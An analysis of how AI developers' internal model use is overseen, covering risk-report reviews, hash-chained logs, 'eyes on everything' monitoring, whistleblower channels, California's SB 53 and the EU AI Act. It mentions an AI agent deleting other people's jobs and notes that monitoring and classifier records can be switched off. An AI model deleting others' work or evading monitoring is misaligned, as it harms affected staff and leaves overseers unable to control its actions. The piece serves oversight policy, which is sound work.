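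Anthropic's policy also allows for formal reviews of its risk reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect some of the company's directors, has been able to order one since April 2026 but had not done so for the August report. Anthropic did use a copy of Mythos 5 to compare a draft with internal messages and code. The review took 24 minutes and included the objection that the company had completely redacted an important incident when it could have published an outline. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the criticism, but a model that the company trains and runs can't be an independent check on it.

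### Records the unit can't change

A log deters gatekeepers only if they can't edit it without being detected. One method is to add to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry and its code. If someone later alters Tuesday's entry, the codes in all later entries no longer match. If METR or a regulator holds a copy of the latest code, it can detect the change even if the chief executive made it.

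This protects what is in the log, but the known failures at Anthropic involved activity that was never logged. The agent that deleted other people's jobs was working for an employee whose use wasn't logged. The setting that turned off the biological classifiers also turned off their records. The August report acknowledges that the monitoring can be disabled in simple ways, which Anthropic describes only in the unredacted version. A leader who got his account exempted from logging could hide his use without breaking the log's chain of codes.

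Anthropic plans to close this gap with what its policy calls an "eyes on everything" state. It would collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by models and people. The developer could also block the model from running when its log isn't working. An engineer with the weights could still run a copy elsewhere, so this protection depends on the two-person rule for weights.

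Who may read the records matters too. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised in its policy to share the unredacted risk reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says that as the company grows, some information has become too sensitive to share so widely. The change follows the principle of least privilege, but it also means fewer people could notice if the public version left out something important. That loss is small while 200 people can read the full reports, but it would be serious if only ten could.

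### Whistleblower channels

Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously to a choice of recipients. One of these must be an executive who doesn't report to the *Responsible Scaling Officer*, the person in charge of carrying out the policy. If the complaint is about that officer, the recipients must include a board member. The board gets a summary of all reports every quarter. The company also promises not to retaliate or use contracts that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

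The policy's special route covers reports about the officer but not about the chief executive. An employee who suspects the chief executive may have to report to one of the executives who work for him, then wait up to three months for the board to hear of it. Anthropic could easily fix this by letting employees send any report to a board member.

The channel also covers violations of only one policy, and misuse by leaders might not violate it. It depends on someone knowing about the misuse. The two dozen people who spoke to Axios show that staff at these companies will talk when they are worried enough, but hundreds or thousands of their colleagues also knew about the models that worried them.

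### Legal duties in California and the EU

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. They must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and the law protects staff who use it.

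The law lets the company decide who can use its models. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a slow accumulation of power probably wouldn't qualify. Its special protection for whistleblowers covers people whose job is to deal with safety risks, so it might not cover an accountant who notices that five executives are using a tenth of the company's computers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Wingrove and Metz put Anthropic's valuation in June at more than $900 billion.

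The EU's AI Act is less clear about models that never leave the company. Most of its duties for general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model on the European market. Its introductory text makes an exception for a company's own model if the use is purely internal, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights. Model 2 might fall under this exception, but a regulator could argue that a model that helps write the next Claude is essential to a product. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that most definitions of "deploy" could be read to cover internal use, though such definitions are weaker than ones that cover it explicitly.

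The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to protect models on the market against insiders, among other threats. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. A developer that reserves its best model for a few of its leaders might therefore have less to explain to the EU than one that sells it.
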